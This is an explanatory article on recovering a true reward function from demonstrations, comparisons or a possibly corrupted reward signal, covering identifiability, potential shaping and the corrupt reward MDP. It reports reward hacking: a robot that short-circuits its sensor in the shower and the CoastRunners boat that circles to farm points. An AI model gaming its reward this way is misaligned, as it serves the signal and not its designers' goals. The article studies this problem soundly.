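# Recovering a true reward function from a possibly corrupted signal

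## Rewards, signals and what it means to identify a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a decision-maker can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The true reward function expresses what the people who build the program want it to do. The program (the learner) receives only a signal about that function, perhaps from a sensor or from a person's approval, and the signal may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) gave the name "reward corruption problem" to the task of learning to optimise the true reward function, at least approximately, when the reward data may be corrupt.

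Part of the problem is an older one that economists and statisticians call identification. Two different reward functions can produce exactly the same signal, and then no amount of data will distinguish them. How much of the true reward function anyone can recover depends on their assumptions about where the signal comes from.

### A robot in two rooms

Researchers usually state these problems in terms of a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in steps. For example, suppose a household robot works in a flat with a kitchen and a bathroom. The *state* is the room the robot is in. At each step it takes an *action*, either staying where it is or moving to the other room. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Go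 to the kitchen and stay there" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every step".

Suppose the owner wants a clean kitchen and has no use for the robot in the bathroom. The reward function then gives, say, 0.8 for each step in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the bathroom. The *return* is the total reward along one course of events. Where the process has no fixed end, researchers usually discount it: they multiply the reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite:

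G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the bathroom, immediately moves to the kitchen and stays there earns 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7.2, while one that never leaves the bathroom earns 0.

A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy. Everitt and colleagues calculate it over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. Over the ten steps after the start, the best policy collects 8. The robot that stays in the bathroom collects no true reward, so its regret is 8. The coin-tossing robot spends on average half of those steps in the kitchen, so its expected regret is 4.

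The same vocabulary applies to much larger systems, such as language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the model's probability of producing each response as the policy.

### True reward, observed reward and the channel between them

The numbers 0.8 and 0 are true rewards, written Ṙ. The learner receives the observed reward, written R̂, which may differ from the true reward. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. We assume that the shower is in the bathroom, that the highest reading is 1, and that the sensor works properly in the kitchen. For a robot that starts in the bathroom, the discounted returns are now as follows.

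| Policy | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay there | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Stay in the bathroom | 0 | 10 |

A learner that maximises what it observes will stand in the shower for ever, and its owner will get nothing from it. (Everitt and colleagues describe the relation between the two rewards with a *corruption function*, which turns the true reward of each state into the observed one.)

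A *reward channel* is anything that carries information about the true reward to the learner. The simplest kind is a reward signal, a number the learner receives as it acts. This number may come from a sensor, a supervisor, or a program that checks the result, such as one that compares a language model's final answer to a math problem with an answer key.

A person's demonstrations are another channel, though they give the learner no numerical reward. The owner walks to the kitchen and scrubs the floor, and the learner looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it works backwards from behaviour to reward.

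People can also judge instead of acting, either by picking the better of two courses of events or by rating each one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) mentions preferences, scalar evaluations and ratings alongside demonstrations as data from which researchers infer rewards. Developers of language models often use both demonstrations and judgements. They first train the model to imitate responses that people have written, then ask people to compare pairs of the model's own responses. Liu and colleagues justify the second step on the practical grounds that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

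*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and judgements as choices from a set of options. Someone comparing two routes chooses one of them, while someone demonstrating a route implicitly chooses it from all the routes they could have taken. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. The paper models the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, so people sometimes choose worse options, but less often than better ones. Much of what follows depends on this assumption about people.

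### Observational equivalence and the identified set

Suppose someone writes down two numbers, x and y, and reveals only that they add up to 10. The pair (x, y) could be (3, 7) or (6, 4), and seeing the total again would not help tell which. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible observation the same probability, as these two pairs do. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, given the stated assumptions. In this example, the total is identifiable but x is not.

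Every pair that adds up to 10 is still possible, but all other pairs are ruled out. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines the *identified set* as all the values that are observationally equivalent to the true one. Here the identified set is the line x + y = 10 in the plane of possible pairs. If x is the true reward of a state and y is the error that a faulty sensor adds to it, the puzzle is a small reward corruption problem.

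Assumptions shrink the set. If neither number is negative, x lies between 0 and 10. If the error y is at most 1 in either direction, x lies between 9 and 11. If the error is zero, x is exactly 10. The data give no reason to prefer one of these assumptions over another, and the most convenient one, zero error, is also the strongest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this trade-off as a "law of decreasing credibility", by which stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

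Comparisons between the robot's two rooms leave a set of possible reward functions of the same shape. In the standard model, which Liu and colleagues describe, a person prefers the first of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of the first minus the reward of the second. The owner therefore prefers a step in the kitchen to a step in the bathroom about 69% of the time, whether the rewards are 0.8 and 0 or 5.8 and 5. Even with unlimited answers from the owner, a learner could work out only that the difference is 0.8, not the level of either reward.

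Real evidence usually arrives piece by piece, and each piece rules out some reward functions. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a floor with a rug on it, where the reward depends on three weights: one for going on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. A person sees two routes and picks the one that avoids the rug. If the person never errs, that choice rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good. It doesn't narrow down the weight on the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of a good route rules out more, because the routes the person passed over include some that miss the goal.

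### Three separate questions

Three questions about a reward function are easily confused: whether unlimited data would determine it, how much data is needed to determine it, and whether a learner can act well without determining it.

Identification concerns what could be learned from unlimited data. Manski traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed reasoning as if one already knew the exact probability distribution of the observations. No finite sample gives that knowledge, but assuming it separates the difficulties that come from having too few observations from those that would remain with infinitely many. Manski's simple example is a survey with missing answers. If 80% of people reply, 60% of those who reply say yes, and nothing is known about why the rest did not reply, the true share of yes is somewhere between 48% and 68%. A survey ten times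 as large would also have ten times as many people who did not reply, so the range would stay the same.

How much data a learner needs is a matter of estimation. A quantity may be identifiable and still hard to estimate, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out, and a guess may happen to land near the truth when the data do not identify it. For comparisons under the standard model, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Even an identified set has to be estimated. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the set of reward functions compatible with an expert's behaviour and proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to estimate it grows at least in proportion to

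(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, ε the error one will accept and δ the chance one will accept of missing that target. A task twice as long needs at least eight times the data by this formula. All that data buys a more accurate outline of the set. It does not make the set any smaller.

Acting well can be much easier than either. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a source of data is sufficient for a purpose exactly when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result for that purpose. The owner's comparisons fix the difference between the rooms at 0.8 and leave the level unknown, but at every level the best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there, so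 the comparisons are sufficient for choosing a policy in this flat.

The answer can change with the data or the task. An owner who never errs and always picks the kitchen gives the learner less information than the owner who picks it 69% of the time, because the flawless answers show only that the kitchen is better, not by how much. That is still enough to decide where the robot should go. But suppose each move between rooms causes wear on the robot equivalent to losing 2 units of reward. With γ = 0.9, moving to the kitchen gains nine times the difference in reward between the rooms. If the difference is 0.8, the move gains 7.2 and the robot should go; if it is 0.1, the move gains 0.9 and the robot should stay. The flawless answers fit both cases, so the learner cannot tell which policy is best, however many answers it collects.

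### Noise and systematic error

More data can correct some faults in a reward signal but not others. If a kitchen sensor reads 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal chance and independently at each step, the average of 100 readings will typically be off by about 0.02, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.002. Errors like these are *random noise*, and they cancel out. The sensor in the shower reads 1 every time, although the true reward there is 0, so even the average of a million readings is 1. This error is *systematic*. It depends on where the robot is and recurs whenever the robot goes back, so repetition only makes the learner surer of a wrong number. Everitt and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward, and that corruption is harder because the observed reward may no longer be right on average.

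Another reason systematic errors do more harm is that a learner seeks out high readings, so it tends to find the places where the signal is too high and stay there. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, build this into their definitions for language models that learn from an automatic checker. Random noise depends at most on whether an answer is right, whereas systematic error depends on the content of the question and answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. In their arithmetic experiments, moderate random noise mostly slowed training, but checkers that systematically accepted certain wrong answers could halt progress early or destroy the model's ability at the task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same broad pattern across 58 studies, though they note that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training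 budget is fixed.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes an early practical case of systematic error, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

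The game counted every target correctly, so the score contained no noise. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the boat's observed reward in the lagoon was high, but its true reward was close to zero because it made no progress and lost the race. The points were equally consistent with designers who wanted the race won and designers who wanted targets hit, so the agent could not have learned from its score which it was working for, however many more laps it ran. In their OpenAI article, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei proposed using other sources of information. They thought a very small amount of human evaluation might have been enough to stop the circling. They also suggested learning from human demonstrations, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course.

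## What perfect observation of behaviour leaves undetermined

Learning from human demonstrations, as Clark and Amodei proposed for the boat race, works only as far as behaviour reveals the reward function behind it. Suppose a learner can observe the demonstrator without limit, gaps or corruption, and knows exactly how the demonstrator turns a reward function into actions. It can then work out the demonstrator's policy perfectly, but usually not the reward function.

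This ambiguity matters when circumstances change. A learner that only had to repeat what it saw could copy the policy without knowing the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades. Predicting its effect requires knowing what investors want from trading, because the tax will change their present habits. Similarly, a robot that has to serve its owner in a new home needs to know what the owner wants.

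### A flawless demonstrator

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A policy π is optimal if nobody could do better, in any state, by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. When the reward depends only on the state, this condition becomes a list of linear inequalities:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

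Here R lists the reward of each state, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the policy's return from each state. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of the next state under the policy and under action a. Every R that satisfies the inequalities explains the behaviour equally well.

Suppose the owner of the two-room flat always goes to the kitchen and stays there. With γ = 0.9, this policy earns 10R(kitchen) from the kitchen and R(bathroom) + 9R(kitchen) from the bathroom. The inequalities require the first value to be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to R(kitchen) ≥ R(bathroom), and the learner can find out nothing more about the rewards however long it watches.

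A reward of 0 in both rooms also satisfies the inequality. More generally, a constant reward function is consistent with any behaviour in any environment, because it makes every choice equally good.

### What more environments can and cannot settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated the causes of this uncertainty. One cause is that some reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. They call this *representational unidentifiability* and regard it as superficial. They remove it by rescaling each reward function so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant reward remains possible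 after any number of observations, so they don't require a learner to succeed when the true reward is constant.

Rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if it multiplies every part of the reward by the same factor. In the earlier example, the robot loses 2 units of reward through wear each time it changes rooms. Doubling the value of the kitchen without doubling this loss can change the best policy.

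*Experimental unidentifiability* is the uncertainty that remains because the learner has watched the agent in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square on the path, y, has a smaller reward. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

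A learner that can design any environment needs very few of them. Amin and Singh's method finds the best state by pairing off the candidates and letting the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. It finds the worst state the same way. Then it offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at a 70% chance of the best state, the given state's reward is 0.7. One environment can test all the states at once, so about 30 environments are enough for 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001.

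Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated a learner that could only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an average largest error of more than 5 in its estimates of the squares' values. In a related setting, *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner faces a series of tasks and receives a demonstration only when its behaviour surprises the person it works for.

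### Potential shaping

Reward functions can also differ by much more than a constant and still lead to the same behaviour. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, called its potential. *Potential shaping* changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next, so over an infinite trajectory only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends on where the agent starts but not on its actions, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the optimal policy stays optimal.

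In the flat, where the reward is 0.8 per step in the kitchen and 0 in the bathroom, take a potential of −2 for the kitchen and 0 for the bathroom. The new reward is 1.0 for staying in the kitchen, 2.8 for leaving it, −1.8 for entering it and 0 for staying in the bathroom. A robot that starts in the bathroom, goes to the kitchen and stays there gets a return of −1.8 + 0.9 × (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7.2, the same as under the original function. One that keeps walking back and forth gets 3.8 under either function. The returns match even though the new rewards, read on their own, might suggest that the owner wanted the kitchen empty.

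Programmers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, a practice called shaping, but some of these rewards had led to strange behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Any other change to the reward function, apart from positive rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

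### Demonstrators who sometimes choose the worse option

As with the owner's comparisons, a demonstrator who errs at a known rate reveals more about the reward function than a flawless one, because how often they err depends on how much better the best action is than the others.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what such a demonstrator reveals. Their agent maximises its reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is Boltzmann-rational about the long run:

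π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of being in s (including future rewards and entropy), and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows π from watching the agent, and we assume it also knows λ, γ and how the environment works. It does not know V. Cao and colleagues proved that V could be any function, because replacing V in the formula with any function v yields a reward function that explains π perfectly.

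The true value function V must satisfy exp(V(s)/λ) = Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). With the constructed reward function and v in place of V, each term of the sum becomes π(a|s) × exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is exp(v(s)/λ) and v satisfies the equation. Because γ is less than 1, no other function does, so v is the value function for this reward.

Suppose the owner heads for the kitchen 80% of the time from either room, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Two choices of v give these rewards:

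| Owner's action | v = 0 in both rooms | v = 2 in the kitchen, 0 in the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stay | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| In the kitchen, go to the bathroom | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| In the bathroom, go to the kitchen | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| In the bathroom, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 |

In the first column, the owner finds it more rewarding to head for the kitchen. In the second, heading for the bathroom brings 0.41 more immediate reward, whichever room the owner is in, but the owner usually goes to the kitchen because that leads to more reward later. Both reward functions produce the 80% exactly.

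The two columns differ by potential shaping, with Φ = −v. The flat has four unknown rewards, and the policy gives two independent numbers, one for each room, so two remain free. In general, one number per state remains free. Skalse and colleagues found the same for a slightly different kind of Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If the reward may also depend on which state an action leads to, an observer can learn only its average over the possible next states from behaviour.

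Economists had reached much the same result earlier, while studying how people make sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. Recent work has extended the result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves a version for very general state and action spaces, where again only shaping and changes to the reward for events that never happen leave behaviour unchanged.

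A common response is to pick one reward function from the set by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the policy, which corresponds to the first column of the table. This simplifies calculation but adds no information about what the owner wants. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make a similar choice by treating the demonstrator as someone who ignores the future.

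### A second demonstrator or a second environment

The learner can separate immediate rewards from future ones by watching someone who weighs the future differently. Suppose a flatmate has the same reward function and λ as the owner, but cares only about the present step (γ = 0). The flatmate will head for the kitchen 80% of the time, like the owner, if the first column of the table is right, but only 40% of the time if the second is right.

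Any other percentage would also be informative. If D is the kitchen's value to the owner minus the bathroom's, the immediate advantage of heading for the kitchen is 1.39 − 0.9D. The learner can infer this advantage from the flatmate's choices and then solve for D. The learner still cannot tell whether both values should be higher by the same amount, but raising both would only add a constant to every reward.

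Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two agents who share a reward function determines that function up to a constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into one that a computer can check. For each action, their test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors and T₁ and T₂ hold the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack (the number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states.

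The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues found that it held for all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares where the two environments differed only in how often a move went astray (40% or 20% of the time). But Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policies can still cause large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly identical.

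The method also depends on the two people wanting the same thing. If the flatmate heads for the kitchen equally often from both rooms, some value of D will fit, however often that is, so the learner couldn't tell if the flatmate had different tastes.

Some parts of a reward function cannot be recovered, no matter how many demonstrators are observed. For example, whether the owner enjoys rainy days has no effect on what they do, because they cannot change the weather. Rolland and colleagues proved that whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, the full reward function is not identifiable. Such state variables are common in economics, where a firm cannot control productivity shocks or swings in demand.

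### Assumptions about the reward itself

Assuming that the reward has a simple form can replace a second demonstrator. If the reward in the flat depends only on the room and not on the action, heading for the kitchen and heading for the bathroom must bring the same immediate reward. This requires 1.39 − 0.9D = 0, so D is 1.54 and each step in the kitchen is worth 1.54 more than a step in the bathroom. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work in other environments, which is roughly that the actions differ enough in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues noticed that this is also the condition under which a second discount factor identifies a reward that does depend on the action.

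Behaviour can refute this assumption but cannot confirm it. An owner who headed for the kitchen 80% of the time from the kitchen but only 60% from the bathroom could not be following a reward that depended on the room alone. An owner who does so 80% of the time from both rooms could be following such a reward, but both columns of the table also fit this behaviour. If the second column is the true one, a learner that relies on the assumption will predict that the impatient flatmate chooses the kitchen 50% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

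Other assumptions restrict the form of the reward. In an investment model with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward from two firms facing different amounts of uncertainty, because productivity was outside the firms' control. They recovered it exactly once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment). *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward is sparse or of low rank, which roughly means that a few numbers or patterns can describe it.

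### Tasks with a fixed end

A deadline can substitute for the impatient flatmate. On the last step of a task, the owner has no future to consider, so they will head for the kitchen only 40% of the time if the second column of the table is right. This requires the learner to see many complete runs of the task and to know that the reward for each action stays the same throughout.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied such tasks in deterministic environments, where each action always has the same result. Their demonstrator chooses each whole course of events, or *trajectory*, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. If one trajectory is e (about 2.72) times as likely as another, its return is higher by 1. With a fixed starting state, behaviour therefore always determines the returns of all possible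 trajectories up to a constant. Kim and colleagues call this *weak identifiability*.

Recovering the reward of each individual action, or *strong identifiability*, requires more. For example, a knight on a chessboard changes square colour with every move. All trajectories with the same starting square and number of moves therefore visit equally many white squares, so a bonus for white squares adds the same amount to each return and cannot be detected from the knight's behaviour. If the knight may also skip a turn, the number of visits to white squares can vary, and the bonus affects its behaviour.

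Kim and colleagues proved more generally that if the agent can get from any situation to any other and the task is long enough, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the environment is *aperiodic*. An environment is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A single place where the agent can stay put is enough to make it aperiodic, because staying put is a loop of length 1. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

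Randomness in the environment can destroy even weak identifiability. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a completely random next state. One state could carry a large extra reward, but the agent cannot steer towards it, so it behaves just as it would if all states were equally good. However, Cao and colleagues extended strong identifiability to random environments where the agent has enough different actions to control where it goes next.

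### Comparisons between whole trajectories

The standard model of comparisons also applies to whole trajectories, with returns in place of rewards. If a person picks a trajectory with return G₁ over one with return G₂ with probability p, then

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

With unlimited answers the learner knows p, and if it also knows β, it can calculate the difference between any two returns. For example, with β = 1, someone who prefers route A to route B 73% of the time and route B to route C 88% of the time must value A about 1 more than B and B about 2 more than C. The three returns could be 3, 2 and 0, or 13, 12 and 10. The whole return function is thus fixed up to a constant. (If the learner doesn't know β, it doesn't know the scale either, and if the person sees only part of each trajectory, the answers may not reflect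 the true returns at all.)

The rewards of individual steps are less certain than the returns. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward function: potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, and any change to the reward for events that can never happen. If the robot always starts in the bathroom, comparisons cannot distinguish the flat's original reward function from the shaped one that gives a reward of 2.8 for leaving the kitchen. If the person can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against nothing, the answers determine the reward of every possible step.

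These results rely heavily on the exact form of the person's errors. If the person made no errors, the learner would find out only which trajectory is better. If a person always prefers A to B and B to C, the learner cannot tell whether they would prefer B for certain to an even chance of A or C. The order alone may therefore not be enough to choose a policy when actions have uncertain results. Preferences between such gambles would supply the missing information, up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. Amin and Singh's experiments used the same kind of choice.

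Combining demonstrations with comparisons from the same environment may narrow down the reward function less than hoped. Skalse and colleagues proved that two data sources together narrow the possibilities further than either alone when each rules out reward functions that the other allows, but they found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments.

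### When the environment changes

Most of this uncertainty is harmless if the robot will work in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues showed that perfect data from optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, or from comparisons with Boltzmann errors, are enough to compute an optimal policy there. Comparisons without errors are the main exception.

Both columns of the table describe the owner's behaviour perfectly while the kitchen door works, but a small change can make them lead to different behaviour. Suppose the door jams, so that anyone who heads for the kitchen from the bathroom stays in the bathroom. A robot that has learned the first column will push at the door for ever, because it gets −0.22 for each attempt and −1.61 for staying put. A robot that has learned the second column will not try, because an attempt now brings −2.02.

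This does not contradict Ng and colleagues' proof that potential shaping is safe in every environment. Their formula uses the potential of the state the agent reaches, whereas the second column subtracts 1.8 whenever the robot tries to enter the kitchen, even if the door stays shut. A reward function inferred from states and actions therefore depends on how the old environment responded to those actions.

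The problem is worse if the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose a button sends the robot to the hall or the garden with equal chance, and we can tell from the robot's behaviour that pressing it earns an average reward of 1. The two outcomes might be worth 1 each, or 101 for one and −99 for the other. If the button in a new building always leads to the garden, pressing it could be excellent or terrible. Skalse and colleagues proved that the average reward for each action whose results have changed could be any number in the new environment. This affects any method that trains a robot in a simulation slightly different from the real world, unless the method makes further assumptions about the reward.

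Transfer does not always require the full reward function, though. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward function inferred from two environments is guaranteed to give an optimal policy in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. The jammed door example does not meet this condition, because a Boltzmann-rational owner's attempts to open the door would show which column was right.

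They tried this on a grid where wind that the agent could not influence pushed it around. The full reward function was not identifiable, but after watching demonstrators under four different distributions of wind, the learner could compute an optimal policy for a new distribution. In the investment model, data from two environments with low uncertainty were enough to predict a firm's behaviour in another where the shocks were at least 15 times as large.

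Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then pick the environments that will most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations the learner needs for its inferred reward to transfer to any dynamics. The rate in that bound does not depend on how many environments are available.

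## Why an unrestricted corrupted signal cannot reveal the true reward

A learner that receives the reward as a number doesn't need to infer it from behaviour. With an accurate sensor, the robot in the two-room flat could visit each room once, read 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the bathroom, and know the whole reward function. Potential shaping and the unknown constant would not be a problem, because the robot would see each state's reward directly. But the sensor may be wrong, and Everitt and colleagues proved that if it may be wrong in any way at all, no learner can guarantee a good result.

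### The corrupt reward MDP

Their model, the *corrupt reward MDP* or CRMDP, is a Markov decision process with a faulty sensor added. It has six parts:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- 𝓡, a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1;
- T(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- Ṙ, the true reward function, which assigns a reward from 𝓡 to each state;
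- C, the corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward.

The observed reward in state s is therefore R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where C_s is the part of the corruption function that applies in s. In the flat, C_kitchen(x) = x, while the short circuit in the shower makes C_bathroom(x) = 1 for every x.

The corruption function is deterministic, so the robot learns everything it can about a room's reward in a single visit. The model also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, but this is a minor restriction because the state can include the last action.

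The robot observes states, its own actions and the readings. Its policy may use this entire history and may be random. The robot does not know T, Ṙ or C, only a *class* of CRMDPs that includes the real one. Any assumption about the sensor makes this class smaller.

Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its *worst-case regret*, the largest expected regret it has in any CRMDP in the class.

### Every true reward function fits every set of readings

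If the class contains every possible corruption function, then any true reward function is consistent with any set of readings, because the sensor could be stuck in each room at the observed reading, so that C_s(x) = R̂(s) for every x. The identified set therefore still contains every reward function after the readings are observed.

For example, suppose rewards come in steps of 0.1, so each room has 11 possible true rewards and the flat has 121 possible reward functions. After the robot reads 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom, all 121 functions remain possible.

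Assigning probabilities helps only if the learner already has some view of how the sensor behaves. If the learner starts by treating all corruption functions as equally likely, whatever the true rewards, then this pair of readings has probability 1/11 × 1/11 under each of the 121 reward functions. The readings therefore leave the learner's beliefs about the true reward unchanged.

Demonstrations also left a large identified set, but the reward functions in it mostly led to the same behavior in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrations. With an unrestricted corrupted signal, the set includes reward functions that lead to different behavior, such as one that gives 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the bathroom and another that gives the reverse.

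### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues turned this disagreement into a limit on how well any learner can do. They called the result a No Free Lunch theorem, after earlier theorems about optimisation. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the class ℳ contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and number of steps t,

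Reg(ℳ, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max_π̌ Reg(ℳ, π̌, s₀, t).

The left side is the worst-case regret of π, and the maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Even the best learner can at most halve that maximum.

The proof pairs each possible world with its reverse. Take any true reward function Ṙ and corruption function C, and define

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The reversal makes the best states the worst and changes the sensor to compensate, so the reading in state s is still C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s). The reversed world is also in the class, because the rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and so 1 − Ṙ(s) is always a possible reward.

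A policy can respond only to what the learner observes, so it visits the same states with the same probabilities in both worlds. At each step, the true rewards in the original and reversed worlds add up to 1. If the policy's expected true return over t steps is G in the original world, it is therefore t − G in the reversed one.

Now let M be the highest expected return that any policy achieves in the original world, and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in the original world does best in the reversed one, where it collects t − m. So the regret of π is

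- M − G in the original world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the reversed world.

The two regrets add up to M − m, which does not depend on G. A policy can therefore reduce its regret in one world only by increasing it in the other, and its regret is at least (M − m)/2 in at least one of them. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the original world with the largest M − m proves the theorem.

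### The robot in the shower

In the flat, the reversal gives the following rewards.

| | Kitchen | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the original world | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the reversed world | 0.2 | 1 |

In the reversed world, the kitchen sensor works backwards and shows 0.8 when the true reward is 0.2. The bathroom sensor is still stuck at 1, but the true reward there is also 1, perhaps because the shower leaks and the owner wants the robot to stand under it with a bucket.

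If the robot spends a fraction x of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 0.8x in the original world and 0.8(1 − x) in the reversed one, ignoring the steps it spends changing rooms. These two regrets add up to 0.8 for every x.

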